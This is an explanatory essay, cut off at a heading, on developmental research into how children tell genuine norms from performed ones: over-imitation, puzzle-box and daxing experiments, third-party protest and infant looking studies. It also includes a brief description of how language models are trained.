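# How Children Tell Genuine Norms from Performed Ones, and What Carries Over to Language Models

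## What is the difference between a genuine norm and a performed one?

A norm is a shared standard of how people should act in a given context, as distinct from how they usually act. Children meet norms alongside habits, accidents, jokes and games, and they hear adults state rules that those adults do not keep. Developmental psychologists have studied how children make sense of this since Jean Piaget's 1932 work on the rules of marble games. A "performed norm" is a rule that a person's action or statement appears to express but that the person does not hold or follow. The term is not standard in developmental psychology.

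Suppose an adult sits down beside a four-year-old with a box of sweets. The adult taps the lid twice, opens the box, says "we always share", and then pockets the sweets without offering any. The next day the girl has a box of her own. With the adult watching, she taps the lid twice and hands a sweet to her brother. Three questions arise, and researchers mostly study them apart from one another:

- Does the action express a rule? The taps may belong to the proper way of opening this box, or they may be an accident, a game or a habit of this one adult.
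- Does the speaker hold the rule professed? "We always share" states a norm plainly, and the pocketed sweets count against the speaker's commitment to it.
- Is the child's own obedience more than a show? She may share because she thinks she should. She may also be engaged in performed compliance, which means following a rule only for an audience, a reward or fear of punishment.

The answers can differ. Sharing may be a real norm in this family even though the adult who announces it is a hypocrite, and the girl may sincerely adopt the norm after learning it from someone who didn't hold it.

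### What makes something a norm

Schmidt and Rakoczy (2023), in *Children's Acquisition and Application of Norms*, give norms four structural features. A norm sets a standard of correctness by which people can judge an act right or wrong. It has normative force, meaning that it gives people a reason to act. It is general, applying to anyone in the relevant circumstances, including oneself. It is also relative to a context. A player may use a hand in handball but not in football, and a boxer may hit a sparring partner but not a colleague at the office. Generality and context relativity are compatible because a rule can apply to everyone but only in certain kinds of situations.

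Normative force is the hardest of these features to define. In their handbook chapter *Developing an understanding of normativity*, Schmidt and Rakoczy distinguish it from physical force and from coercion. People can always break a norm, which they can't do with gravity, and someone who acts at gunpoint is obeying a threat rather than a norm.

The four features distinguish cases of tapping the box that look identical from outside. If the adult's finger slipped, there was no right way to do it. If the adult just likes tapping, nobody else has a reason to tap. If tapping loosens a tight lid, a child who skips it makes a practical mistake. Schmidt and Rakoczy also count this as breaking a norm, one of instrumental rationality (use suitable means to your ends). If tapping is how people in this household open such a box, a child who skips it breaks a convention. Children often copy steps that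 plainly play no part in reaching the goal, which is called over-imitation. One explanation is that they take these steps for conventions.

*The Psychology of Normative Cognition*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines norms differently, as a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden, and adds that social sanctions maintain the resulting regularities in behaviour. Heyes (2024), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, objects to starting from rules or standards. Heyes argues that "standard" can mean either a level of quality or what is common, and that "rule" suggests people store norms as sentences in their heads, which should not be assumed without evidence. Heyes starts instead from three kinds of behaviour: compliance, which is acting in ways the group approves; enforcement, which is reacting well to approved acts and badly to forbidden ones; and commentary,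 which is saying what people ought to do.

In this scheme, the adult with the sweets supplies commentary without compliance. Heyes counts an act as compliance, rather than mere conformity, to the extent that it fits what the group enforces or says. A child therefore learns less about whether tapping is a norm from the taps alone than from a grandmother who frowns when somebody forgets to tap.

A theory that Heyes otherwise disputes provides a demanding criterion for judging the girl's own sharing. Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich proposed in 2006 that people are motivated to comply with norms as ends in themselves, even where a breach would almost certainly go unnoticed. For example, people tip in restaurants they will never visit again. Heyes accepts that people have such intrinsic motives, at least for punishing rule-breakers, but thinks that laboratory games exaggerate their strength.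 Adults in those games pay to punish strangers, but the experimenter is always watching and the players may want to make a good impression. Outside the laboratory, people in Western populations seldom make sacrifices to punish someone on another person's behalf when nobody is looking.

### Expecting that someone will, and expecting that someone should

The word "norm" has a second, statistical sense, as in "it is the norm to go to the bakery on Saturday mornings". Someone who knows that a neighbour does this has a descriptive expectation, a belief about what the neighbour will do. If the neighbour stays in bed one Saturday, the expectation was false, but the neighbour has done nothing wrong. A normative expectation is about what someone ought to do. A customer who walks to the front of a queue breaches a normative expectation without proving it false. The other customers still think that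 people should wait their turn, and they now have grounds to complain.

Philosophers distinguish descriptive from normative expectations by their direction of fit. A descriptive expectation, like a weather forecast, has to match the world and needs correcting when it doesn't. When someone's conduct doesn't match a normative expectation, the conduct needs correcting. Schmidt and Rakoczy add that normative expectations also represent how things stand, so they inform people as well as motivating them to follow the rule themselves and to criticise others who break it.

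A person can hold both expectations at once, even when they conflict. After a week of seeing the adult pocket the sweets, the four-year-old may confidently predict that the adult will keep them all and still think the adult ought to share.

Children do not always keep the two apart, however, and neither do adults. Heyes reviews evidence that people infer what is right from what is common. In one study, children aged 4 to 13 learned that a certain kind of music was common in a group. They then disapproved of a member who listened to something else, and gave reasons such as "that's not allowed". Paulus and Schmidt, in *The early development of the normative mind*, describe work by Andrew Shtulman and Jonathan Phillips in which preschoolers went further, judging physically unlikely events to be immoral and immoral acts to be impossible. A child who says "you can't do that" may therefore be referring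 to a rule, a regularity or a supposed law of nature, and experimenters have to find out which.

### Four ways of testing children

The simplest method is to watch what children do where a rule applies. Piaget did this with marbles, checking whether the players' moves followed the rules of the game. Observation shows whether conduct fits a norm, but not why. Schmidt and Rakoczy give the example of a toddler who pushes a pawn one square forward on a board. The move is legal, but the toddler may know nothing about chess. An older child who knows the rule may follow it out of preference or fear of sanctions. The girl's gift to her brother, seen once and with the adult in the room, is therefore very little evidence of whether she has made the rule her own.

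Interviews reveal more about the child's reasons. Researchers describe a transgression, then ask whether it was wrong and why. In the moral/conventional task, they also ask whether the act would still be wrong elsewhere or if an authority allowed it, and even preschoolers answer differently for moral and conventional rules. The method excludes infants because the child must be able to follow a story and answer questions. It also measures whether children know the prevailing rules more directly than whether they feel bound by them. A child could know the rules without feeling bound by them, as a traveller can with a country's customs. Schmidt and Rakoczy cite work by the psychologist Elliot Turiel that partly addresses this limitation. In that work, children drew similar distinctions for real and hypothetical transgressions, and their observed social behaviour also reflected the difference.

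Researchers test for normative force by looking for third-party protest, a child's objection to a violation that does not affect the child. In the usual experiment, a hand puppet breaks the rules of a game the child has just learned. A child who says "that's wrong" has no personal grievance and is applying the standard to someone else. Schmidt and Rakoczy consider spontaneous protest very good evidence that a child understands a norm, and they read these studies as showing a robust understanding by the age of two or three. Silence is much harder to interpret, because the child may be shy, indifferent or unaware of the rule.

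Researchers also disagree about the use of puppets in these studies. Rakoczy (2022) argues that some questions about young children, including how they enforce norms on others, currently can't be studied without them. Critics doubt that children see a puppet as an agent who can be bound by rules. Stengelin, Haun and Kanngiesser (2023), in *Simulating Peers*, tested this with 144 German children aged three and a half to four and a half. The children credited puppets with less of a mind than peers or adults, but their responses to norms varied little between the three. Revencu and Csibra (2024), in *Puppets as symbols in early development*, review the arguments and conclude that using symbolic figures does not by itself undermine such studies, although how children interpret the figures remains an open question. Heyes's point about the watching experimenter seems a bigger problem for the third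 question.

Heyes's point about the watching experimenter raises a difficulty, because a child who corrects a puppet in the laboratory does so with adults nearby, and some of the protest may be for the adults' benefit.

Infants can't answer questions or protest in words, so researchers measure where and how long they look, how wide their pupils grow and which of two characters they choose. In the violation-of-expectation method, an infant sees one event that fits a suspected expectation and one that breaks it, and longer looking at the second suggests surprise. *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm* (Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon, 2024) defends the method as a way to assess how infants expect events to unfold, whether or not the expectation is valid. In one experiment it describes, infants of four and a half months looked longer when a hand released a box in midair and the box stayed there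 than when the hand released it on a platform. The infants apparently expected the box to fall, but this is no reason to think they believed it had a duty to fall.

From about 15 months, infants also expect a person to divide goods equally between two recipients. A long look at an unequal split could mean that the infant finds the split unfair or only unusual. Both readings predict the same look, because people who think others should share usually also think they will. A normative expectation differs in that it calls for the conduct to change, which looking time does not measure. Schmidt and Rakoczy conclude that such measures alone cannot, in principle, separate expectations about what people will do from expectations about what they ought to do.

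In *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms*, Köster and Hepach (2024) showed 11-month-old infants two cartoon characters performing the same arbitrary action, such as knocking two balls together. A third character then copied them or did something different, and the pair either welcomed it or became angry and excluded it. The infants' pupils widened more when the pair rejected a character who had conformed or welcomed one who had not. Looking times showed no such effect. Köster and Hepach favour interpreting the result as implicit normative understanding, but grant that a critic could call that understanding descriptive. This is a strong objection, because an infant can predict that a group will punish deviance without thinking deviance is wrong, and by their own account the pupil response reflected what infants expected the pair to do rather than the infants' own evaluation.

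Preference tests measure which character an infant likes, and their results conflict. Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, repeated a well-known experiment in 37 laboratories, with 567 infants in the final sample. Of those who saw one character help a climber up a hill and another push the climber down, 49.34% chose the helper, which is no different from chance. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, replaced the hill with a dropped ball and measured looking instead of reaching, and 22 of their 24 infants looked longer at the helper. The larger study is stronger evidence about the hill experiment, but the results could both be right because the studies differed in age, story and measure. Even a reliable preference would show only that infants like helpers, not that they judge hindering to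 be wrong.

Woo and colleagues also tested characters who helped four times and hindered once, or the reverse. Infants showed no reliable preference, and their looking gave no sign that they had noticed the change. When an adult preaches sharing but keeps the sweets, the inconsistency is subtler because it is between words and actions, so these measures are unlikely to detect a judgement of sincerity in the first year.

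### How developers train a language model

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. Developers usually train it in stages. In pretraining, they adjust its internal numbers, or parameters, so that it better predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, which includes rules that people follow, state, mock and break. Fine-tuning is further training on chosen examples or rewards. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with the responses they want, to make those responses more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, a scoring procedure assigns each a reward, and training makes highly rewarded responses more likely. The reward may come from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests, or from a second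 model trained to predict which of two responses people prefer.

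## Why do children copy steps that serve no purpose?

Psychologists have spent two decades studying why children copy an adult's unnecessary steps, such as tapping twice on the lid of a box. Their experiments mainly provide evidence about whether children think an action expresses a rule. They also provide some evidence about whether children conform for show, because the adult who demonstrated the steps is sometimes still in the room.

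### The puzzle box

This research grew out of an experiment by Horner and Whiten in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children* (2005). They built two boxes of the same design, one opaque and one transparent, each with a reward at the bottom of a sloping tube. A demonstrator removed a bolt from the top of the box and pushed a rod into the hole underneath, where it struck a barrier. She then opened a door at the front, pushed the rod into the tube and pulled out the reward. The steps at the top did not help her get the reward, but only the transparent box let an observer see this.

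Twelve chimpanzees aged two to six, at a sanctuary in Uganda, and 16 children aged 41 to 59 months, at two Scottish nurseries, each watched three demonstrations before their first try. Half of each group began with the opaque box and half with the transparent one. Horner and Whiten counted how often they pushed the rod into the useless top hole, as a share of all the times they pushed it into either hole. The medians were:

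| | Began with | Opaque box | Transparent box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees | opaque box | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees | transparent box | 8% | 0% |
| Children | opaque box | 71% | 80% |
| Children | transparent box | 80% | 75% |

Chimpanzees that began with the opaque box copied the useless steps, then almost stopped once they could see inside. Those that began with the transparent box hardly copied the steps with either box, apparently because they carried over what they had learned from the first. Pursuing the same result without copying the method is called emulation. According to *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, a review of research on apes and children, there is still no evidence that apes copy steps they can see are irrelevant.

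The children copied at about the same rate whichever box they had. Only their copying with the transparent box counts as over-imitation under the definition in *‘Over-imitation’*, a review of 54 studies by Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues. With an opaque box, copying everything is a sensible way of learning how it works.

Horner and Whiten left the children alone with the box because, in a pilot study, children had told the experimenter they thought the game was about copying and were eager to show her how well they could do it. In the main experiment, she told each child to do whatever they thought necessary to get the reward, a sticker, and said she would be outside and couldn't see. An inconspicuous camera recorded them. The children copied the useless steps anyway, and usually removed the evidence of what they had done by putting the bolt and door back before calling her.

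Even infants don't copy everything. György Gergely and colleagues reported in 2002 that 14-month-olds who saw an adult work a switch with her head tended not to copy this if her hands had been full, which explained the odd method. Psychologists call this rational imitation. It suggests that infants already consider why someone acts as she does, though it isn't over-imitation, because pressing a switch with one's head does work. Older children also leave out apparent accidents. Stephen Want and Paul Harris had a demonstrator say "Oops" after a useless step, and three-year-olds could leave the step out of their own attempts. Horner and Whiten point out that those children saw only one demonstration, so the "Oops" may not be the only reason they could do this. Either way, over-imitation is more selective than a reflex to repeat whatever an adult does.

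### Three explanations

Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, propose that children mistake useless steps for causes because they automatically treat every purposeful action on a new object as necessary, even when they could see that it isn't. Children grow up among tools whose workings they can't see, and what adults do on purpose is usually a good guide to what matters. A related proposal is that children copy everything first and drop the useless parts later. They needn't believe that each step works, only that it probably has some point.

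Ben Kenward and colleagues hold that the child takes the unnecessary step to be a rule for opening such a box. Stefanie Keupp, Tanya Behne and Hannes Rakoczy (2018), who have developed a similar account, explain that a child who thinks this should expect everyone to perform the step and regard leaving it out as a mistake.

Mark Nielsen emphasises the child's wish to be like the person demonstrating or to share an experience with them, as do Harriet Over and Malinda Carpenter. Over and Carpenter propose that children copy selectively when they want to learn how something works and faithfully when they want to get on with someone. They add that children may also want to learn the social rules of the situation, which makes their explanation compatible with the rule account.

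The explanations lead to different expectations about what children will do:

| Why the child copies | An adult says to skip useless steps | The child is alone | Someone else skips the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes the step for a cause | Still copies | Still copies | Expects that person to fail |
| Takes the step for a rule | Could go either way | Still copies, if she feels bound by the rule | Objects |
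| Wants to be like the model | Copies less | Copies less | Has little reason to object |

### Do children think the useless step works?

Lyons and colleagues tried to discourage copying as much as they could. They first trained 63 children, aged three to five, to spot useless steps. An experimenter took toy dinosaurs out of familiar containers, for instance by tapping a plastic jar with a feather and then unscrewing the lid. He asked which actions he "had to do" and which were "silly", and praised the children for correct answers. He then took a toy turtle out of an unfamiliar, largely transparent object, again including a useless step. He told the child to get the turtle out in any way they liked, then left the room.

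Even after the training, children who saw a demonstration on the new objects still copied the useless steps. Their odds of operating the useless mechanism were 147 times as high on one object, and five times as high on another, as those of children who had the same training but saw no demonstration on the new objects. Children who had done best in training copied just as much as the rest.

The experimenter later told the children that the study was over. Pretending to be in a hurry, he asked them to check whether an assistant had put the turtles back. Copying did not fall significantly on two of the three objects. It fell on the third but stayed well above the level without a demonstration. In another experiment, with 29 children, he warned them that he might do something "silly and extra" and told them to do only what they had to do. They copied about as often as children who had not been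 warned.

A wish to please or resemble the experimenter does not easily explain these results, because he had left the room and had just taught the children that some of his actions were silly. The rule account fits the results better, because people also "have to" do what a rule requires. The training did link "have to" to mechanics, since the experimenter explained that the dinosaur wouldn't come out unless he took the lid off. But a child could accept this about a jar and still suppose that a strange new object had its own procedure.

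To test the causal account more directly, Lyons and colleagues made a container in two halves. The experimenter performed a useless step on one half and took the turtle out of the other. The halves were joined by a connector for some children and separate for others. Even young infants seem to expect that one object can't mechanically affect another without touching it, so a child looking for causes should ignore the step when the halves were separate. Children did copy it much less in that case, no more than children who had seen no demonstration. This is the best evidence for the causal account, but the sample was again only 29 children, and the difference only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04). A rule-based account could also explain the result, because children may not see an adult's action on a separate object as part of opening this one.

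Kenward and colleagues asked five-year-olds, before their turn, whether they would perform the useless step and why. Of those who then copied it, only 10% gave a causal reason, and the other 90% couldn't justify it at all. This suggests that children don't consciously believe the step works, but it doesn't rule out the automatic process Lyons and colleagues propose, which a child might be unable to put into words.

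In *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014) used ordinary objects so simple that children could hardly misunderstand how they worked. A demonstrator tapped the top of a box twice before lifting the lid, or turned a block through a full circle before adding it to a tower. The 94 children, aged five to eight, then had to get the same result as quickly as they could. Children who watched the demonstrator in person copied an average of 2.9 of the five useless steps, compared with 1.2 for those who watched her on video. Afterwards, the children rated clips of the actions on a scale from sensible to silly. Relative to the useful steps, they rated the useless steps they had copied as slightly sillier than the ones they had left out.

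That last difference was borderline significant (p = 0.05), but if the causal account were right, children would find the steps they copy sensible, and there was no sign that they did. Copying also increased with age, even though older children were better at telling silly steps from sensible ones. Marsh and colleagues suggest that mistakes about causes may matter more before age five, and social motives later. Their results don't show which social motive was at work, since people can find a custom silly and still think they ought to keep it.

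### Is it a rule, or a wish to be like the model?

Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2013) studied how children reacted when a puppet left out the useless step. They had presented the actions to some children as a method and to others as a way of getting a result. Children objected to the omission, more so when the adult had stressed the method. Keupp and colleagues conclude that neither affiliation nor causal confusion readily explains this. Children who only wanted to resemble the adult would have little reason to mind what anyone else did with the box. If they believed the step was mechanically necessary, they might correct the puppet, but stressing the method shouldn't have made them object more.

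In research on framing, Cristine Legare and colleagues distinguish between looking for a physical reason behind each action in a demonstration and looking for a social convention. Children copy more faithfully when they are looking for a convention. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* (Schleihauf and Hoehl, 2021) lists cues that encourage children to look for one, including language about how people ought to do something, repetition, and actions that leave an object just as it was. Turning a block through a full circle is one such action. The framing experiments show that children copy more when something suggests a convention, but not that they assume a convention when nothing suggests it.

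Other evidence suggests that children copy because they want to affiliate. Marsh and colleagues describe experiments in which children copied more after watching a group exclude one character, and more from a sociable demonstrator than from an aloof one. *Children Overimitate Adults and Peers More Than Puppets* reports that children copied human models slightly more. These effects are also compatible with rule learning, because following a group's customs is one way to belong to it. A child might also copy an aloof adult less because the adult doesn't seem to be teaching anything.

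### Why it matters who is in the room

In 2011, Nielsen and Cornelia Blank showed children two adults opening a box, one with useless steps and one without. The children knew the short way, yet they still performed the useless steps when the adult who had demonstrated them stayed in the room. McGuigan, Gladstone and Cook (2012), in *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans*, adapted the design for adults because they over-imitate too. In a comparison of 125 children aged three to eight from two rural Namibian populations and a German city, all three groups also copied more actions when the adult was present.

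These findings seem to contradict those of Horner and Whiten and of Lyons and colleagues, in whose studies children copied freely after the experimenter had left. The main difference is that the children in Horner and Whiten's study had seen only one way of opening the box, so copying all of it was a safe choice even with nobody to please. The children in Nielsen and Blank's study had seen two ways that both worked, so they could choose the one used by the adult who was still in the room. In either case, an adult's presence can increase copying, because children may want to please the adult or may think the adult is checking whether they paid attention.

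Experimenters have not always kept track of whether the demonstrator or another adult was present, and Hoehl and colleagues include this among the "hidden factors" that vary between studies and can lead researchers to different conclusions. Researchers who test children in front of the demonstrator are likely to find social motives, while those who leave children alone after a single demonstration will find copying that social motives don't easily explain.

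Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, placed a transparent puzzle box among the games at Edinburgh Zoo. While a real visitor stood nearby, a researcher posing as a visitor opened the box with useless steps, laughed at the note inside, put it back and left. Of 100 visitors who saw her and then got the note out themselves, 84 performed some or all of the useless steps, compared with 18 of 121 visitors who hadn't seen anyone use the box. Adults copied as much as children, and none of the visitors thought they were being watched or taking part in an experiment.

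A wish to impress an experimenter can't explain that. The visitors might still have thought they were learning the proper way to use the exhibit, or might have copied a stranger because it was easier than working the box out. The study shows how robust the behaviour is but says little about why it happens.

### A test of two processes

Schleihauf and Hoehl propose that the explanations apply at different moments. At first, children copy without much thought, especially when a step looks like it would normally have an effect, such as pushing a button on the box. They start to deliberate when a step clearly has no connection with the box, or when they learn of a shorter way. Whether they like the person demonstrating or think the step is a rule should matter only once they are deliberating.

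They tested this with 89 five- and six-year-olds, 28 of them in a comparison group that saw no demonstration. The other children sat painting with three experimenters. One experimenter tore up another's picture, and the third comforted the victim and gave her a new sheet of paper. Either the culprit or the helper then took a marble out of a transparent box by a roundabout method. She clapped, moved a lever, tapped a rod on her palm, pressed a button with the rod and used it to lift out the marble. Only the last step was needed. The child then had a turn alone. Afterward, the other of these two experimenters demonstrated the short way, and the child had another turn alone.

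If children copy without deliberating at first, they should copy the culprit as readily as the helper on the first turn. On the second turn, those who learned the roundabout method from the helper should be more reluctant to give it up. After children learned of a shorter way, the estimated probability of copying a useless step fell from 43.6% on the first turn to 17.7% on the second. But the drop did not differ significantly between children who had learned from the helper and those who had learned from the culprit, so the main analysis did not support the prediction about the helper.

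Schleihauf and Hoehl find partial support in a separate comparison. On the second turn, children who had learned the useless steps from the helper still performed them significantly more often than children who had seen no demonstration, while children who had learned them from the culprit did not. This is weak support, because the helper and culprit groups may still not differ significantly from each other. On the first turn, children copied an average of 2.1 of the four useless steps from the helper and 1.6 from the culprit. That difference was not significant either, but with groups of about 30 children, this doesn't show that the demonstrator's character made no difference.

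The type of step seemed to matter more. The estimated probability of copying was 55.8% for the lever and the button, which were part of the box, and 9.6% for clapping and tapping the rod. But the lever is weak evidence of copying, because half of the children in the comparison group moved it without having seen anyone do it, and only slightly more, 35 of 61, moved it on their first turn after a demonstration. The button is better evidence, because 3 of 28 children pressed it unprompted, compared with 45 of 61 after the demonstration.

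The finding that children copy people more than puppets is also hard to explain with this theory. If the theory is right, a useless step that touches the container should set off copying no matter who performs it, but children copied people more whether or not the step touched the container. A defender could reply that a puppet's actions look less purposeful and so don't set off copying.

### Children who copy less, and tasks that measure too little

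Most of these experiments took place in Europe and North America. *Some culture is hiding in plain sight in research on child development* (Stengelin, 2026) concludes that over-imitation is widespread where children learn from adults in formal lessons, and much rarer in subsistence communities that put little emphasis on schooling. *Cultural Variation in the Use of Overimitation by the Aka and Ngandu* (Berl and Hewlett, 2015) studied Aka hunter-gatherers and their Ngandu farming neighbours in the Congo Basin. Aka children copied fewer useless steps than Aka adults did.

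Some studies find smaller differences between cultures in how children copy useless steps. One compared German children with children of the Haiǁom, a Namibian people who until recently lived by hunting and gathering. About the same proportion of each group copied at least one useless step, though the German children who copied did so more consistently across tasks. An earlier study of Bushman communities in southern Africa found copying much like that of city children. Differences between tasks may explain some of the conflicting results, since a long demonstration requires more attention and memory.

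The low rates of over-imitation among Aka children matter for any theory that over-imitation is how children learn norms. Aka children grow up with customs and obligations, as children everywhere do, so if they seldom copy useless steps, they must learn those norms some other way. Schooling may teach children to treat an adult's demonstration as a lesson to reproduce in full.

Marin, Richert and Fong (2026), in *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children’s overimitation*, argue that the usual methods also limit what researchers can conclude about the children who do copy. Most tasks involve a box with a prize inside, but many rituals have no visible result. Preparing bread as an offering to ancestors, for example, looks like ordinary cooking but is meant to welcome their spirits. The prize itself may also motivate children, and its appeal varies from child to child. Researchers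 rarely describe how much the demonstrator chatted or played with the child beforehand, or how the demonstrator responded to the child's questions and remarks, though either could affect copying.

Their criticism of scoring matters most for rules. Researchers usually record only whether a child performed a step, so a child who taps once gets the same score as one who taps three times, as the demonstrator did. They also often ignore the order of the steps. But number and order are essential to many customs. A prayer, for example, may require a fixed number of repetitions and washing beforehand.

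The few experiments that recorded how children performed the copied steps had mixed results. Horner and Whiten's demonstrator either pushed the bolt out or dragged it out, and the children almost always used the method they had seen. Lyons and colleagues found similarly close matches except where the adult's technique was awkward. When he turned a wire cage by a badly placed handle, 78% of the children who copied the useless turn used an easier grip. That would be odd if they saw the whole performance as a ritual, though a rule could require turning the cage without specifying the grip.

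### How far does copying show that a child has learned a rule?

Copying by itself is weak evidence that a child sees a rule. A child left alone with a box after one demonstration may copy because she sees a rule, because she mistakes a step for a cause, or because doing everything is the safest plan. If the demonstrator is watching, she may also be copying for that person's benefit. The evidence is much stronger if she also objects when someone else leaves the step out, as in the experiment by Keupp and colleagues. If she kept performing the step alone after learning that it was unnecessary, that would be evidence that she had made the rule her own, but Schleihauf and Hoehl found that most copying disappeared under those conditions.

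*Spreading the game* (Stengelin, Böckler-Raettig and colleagues, 2022) tested whether children who over-imitate are also quicker to take up other arbitrary practices, as we would expect if over-imitation were a good measure of how readily children learn conventions. The researchers divided 64 five-year-olds into those who over-imitated and those who didn't, and taught both groups new games that had no practical purpose. The two groups differed little in how many elements of the games they adopted and passed on.

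## When does a child take an action to be a rule?

A child who copies an adult's odd action may or may not think that everyone ought to do it that way. To find out, experimenters watch for third-party protest, in which the child objects when somebody else does it differently. They usually invent the action themselves, so that no child can have learned a rule about it at home. The experiments also show that children need little evidence before they take an action to express a rule.

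### The daxing game

The best-known experiment of this kind uses an invented game called "daxing". In *The Sources of Normativity*, Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008) tested 24 three-year-olds and 24 two-year-olds from German daycare centres. The children first met a puppet, Max, who made practical mistakes such as forgetting a tool he needed. This got them used to him and showed them that they could step in.

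Max then left, and an adult brought out a Styrofoam board with a gutter at one end, a building block, and two pieces of wood that fitted together to make a bat. The adult used the bat to push the block into the gutter, and called this daxing. The adult also tipped the board so that the block slid into the gutter, but treated this as an accidental mistake. After the child had a turn, Max came back, announced "I'm gonna dax now!" and tipped the board. He did this twice, taking about 15 seconds each time, while a camera recorded what the child said and did.

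Each child also did control tasks, in which the adult presented both actions as equally possible and named neither. Max said only that he was going to show the child something, then did the same thing as in the other tasks. Children who simply disliked his action would have objected in both kinds of task.

Rakoczy and colleagues counted an objection as normative protest if it used the language of right and wrong ways of doing things, such as "No! It does not go like this!" They counted orders such as "Take the stick!" separately, as imperative protest. An order may express only the child's own wishes. But if children give more orders when Max makes a mistake than when the same action is not a mistake, that is still some evidence that they take the action to be governed by a rule.

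In these control tasks the children had learned no rule, so the comparison could not show whether they knew that a rule holds only while people are playing. In a second version, designed to test this, the adult and the child first built with blocks, then played a more complicated game of daxing. One block, half red and half blue, served as a die, and a player could put a block into a hole in a Styrofoam wall only when the die landed blue side up. Max then came in. In some tasks he said he would dax too, and in others that he would rather build, but in both he built with the blocks. Another 24 three-year-olds played this version, and 24 more two-year-olds played a simpler one without the die.

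The table gives the size of the difference between the two conditions as partial eta squared. This is the share of the variation in protest that comes from whether Max's act was a mistake, after excluding differences in how much children protest in general.

| Version | Age | Normative protest | Protest of either kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tipping the board | 3 | 0.32 | 0.21 (both ages together) |
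| Tipping the board | 2 | 0.05 (not significant) | 0.21 (both ages together) |
| Building with the blocks | 3 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Building with the blocks | 2 | too rare to analyse | 0.23 |

Three-year-olds objected when Max said he was going to dax but then built with the blocks. They hardly ever objected to building when he had said he was going to build. Two-year-olds showed a similar pattern, but they protested mostly by giving orders, so it is less clear that they had a rule in mind. Children who had corrected Max more often during the warm-up also protested more in the first version of the game (r = 0.46). Some of the children who didn't protest may have noticed his mistake but been too shy to mention it.

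### One odd action

The adult in the daxing game made it easy to infer a rule by naming the right action and treating the other as a mistake. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2010) removed most of these cues in *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*. The adult never said how the action "goes", and the researchers varied whether the adult seemed to be teaching and whether they treated the action as familiar or seemed to make it up on the spot. Three-year-olds inferred a rule without any teaching, as long as the adult treated the action as familiar.

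Children had even less evidence of a rule in a later experiment, reported in *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (Schmidt, Butler and colleagues, 2016). Three-year-olds happened to see a stranger pull junk out of a rubbish bag and do something pointless with it. In one case, as Schmidt and Rakoczy describe it, the stranger used a piece of wood to push a damaged snail shell forward a little. The children copied the action and protested when someone else later handled the junk differently. They did not infer a rule if the stranger had marked the action as an accident.

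Schmidt, Butler and colleagues call these children "promiscuous normativists", a play on "promiscuous teleology", children's tendency to assume that natural objects exist for a purpose. Some years earlier, in *The Early Ontogeny of Social Norms*, Rakoczy and Schmidt had raised the possibility that children infer rules this readily, partly because it would explain over-imitation. Children who assume that deliberate actions follow rules unless something suggests otherwise will learn real customs quickly, but will also infer some that don't exist.

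The actor's behavior also affects how strongly children infer a rule. Butler and colleagues (2015) note that young children treat almost any confident, intentional action on a new object as normative. In their experiment, three-year-olds protested when newcomers did something else, whether or not the adult had deliberately taught them the action, but those who had been taught kept protesting for longer as more newcomers deviated.

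A person's confidence doesn't reliably show whether anyone else follows a rule, because people can be confident about a private habit or can fake confidence. Nothing in the junk experiment suggests that a three-year-old would notice either, since the stranger wasn't following any rule and the children enforced one anyway.

### What limits a rule

Although children find rules readily, they are fairly careful about when the rules apply. Once Max announced that he would rather build, they no longer held him to the rules of daxing. A change of place can also release someone from a rule. In *Young children's understanding of the context-relativity of normative rules in conventional games*, Rakoczy, Brosche and colleagues (2009) used familiar objects in the ordinary way at one location and as game pieces at another. Three-year-olds treated the ordinary use as a mistake only at the game's location.

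Pretend play has rules too, though nobody needs to state them. Once two players have agreed that a stone is soap, there are right and wrong things to do with it. Rakoczy (2008), in *Taking Fiction Seriously*, reports that two- and three-year-olds protested when a puppet joined a game like this and made a wrong move. In Wyman, Rakoczy and Tomasello's *Normativity and context in young children's pretend play* (2009), three-year-olds objected when a character used an object for its real purpose after joining the game, but not when she hadn't joined. They could also switch between two pretend games that gave the same object different identities, and keep track of what each game allowed. So an action can be make-believe and still express a genuine rule, and three-year-olds seem to have no trouble with this.

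Even younger children respond to whether an adult presents an action as a shared practice or as a personal taste. In *Eighteen-Month-Old Infants Correct Non-Conforming Actions by Others* (Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello, 2019), an adult taught infants a simple action with an object. The adult stressed to some infants that this is how "we" do it, and presented it to others as an individual preference. When a puppet then did something else, the infants who had heard about "we" corrected it more. Schmidt and Rakoczy take this as an early grasp of agreements between particular people, but do not think infants this age fully understand that norms apply to everyone.

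In another experiment that Schmidt and Rakoczy describe, a three-year-old and a group of puppets discussed a new rule for a game. The children enforced the rule if everyone agreed to it, but let violations pass if anyone dissented, even when 90% were in favor. This is hard to reconcile with the junk experiment, where one stranger's action was enough for children to infer a rule. Perhaps children who hear open disagreement conclude that the matter is still undecided, whereas a stranger who simply acts gives them no reason to think there was anything to decide.

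Children also infer rules from what is common in a group. Steven Roberts and colleagues introduced children to an invented group, the Hibbles, most of whom wore red clothes. Although the children had learned only what Hibbles do, they concluded that a new Hibble should wear red. They similarly disapproved of group members with unusual taste in music.

The children may not have thought the Hibbles had a rule about what to wear. Heyes cites work by Emily Foster-Hanson and colleagues in which children and adults also disapproved of animals that behave unusually for their kind. Few people think animals have conventions, so disapproval of a Hibble in blue may come from a broader idea of what a proper member of a category is like. Adults also mix what is common with what is good. When Adam Bear and Joshua Knobe taught adults about an invented hunting tool, the "stagnar", the adults' sense of a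 normal length depended on both which lengths were common and which were good for hunting.

### How much evidence is one action?

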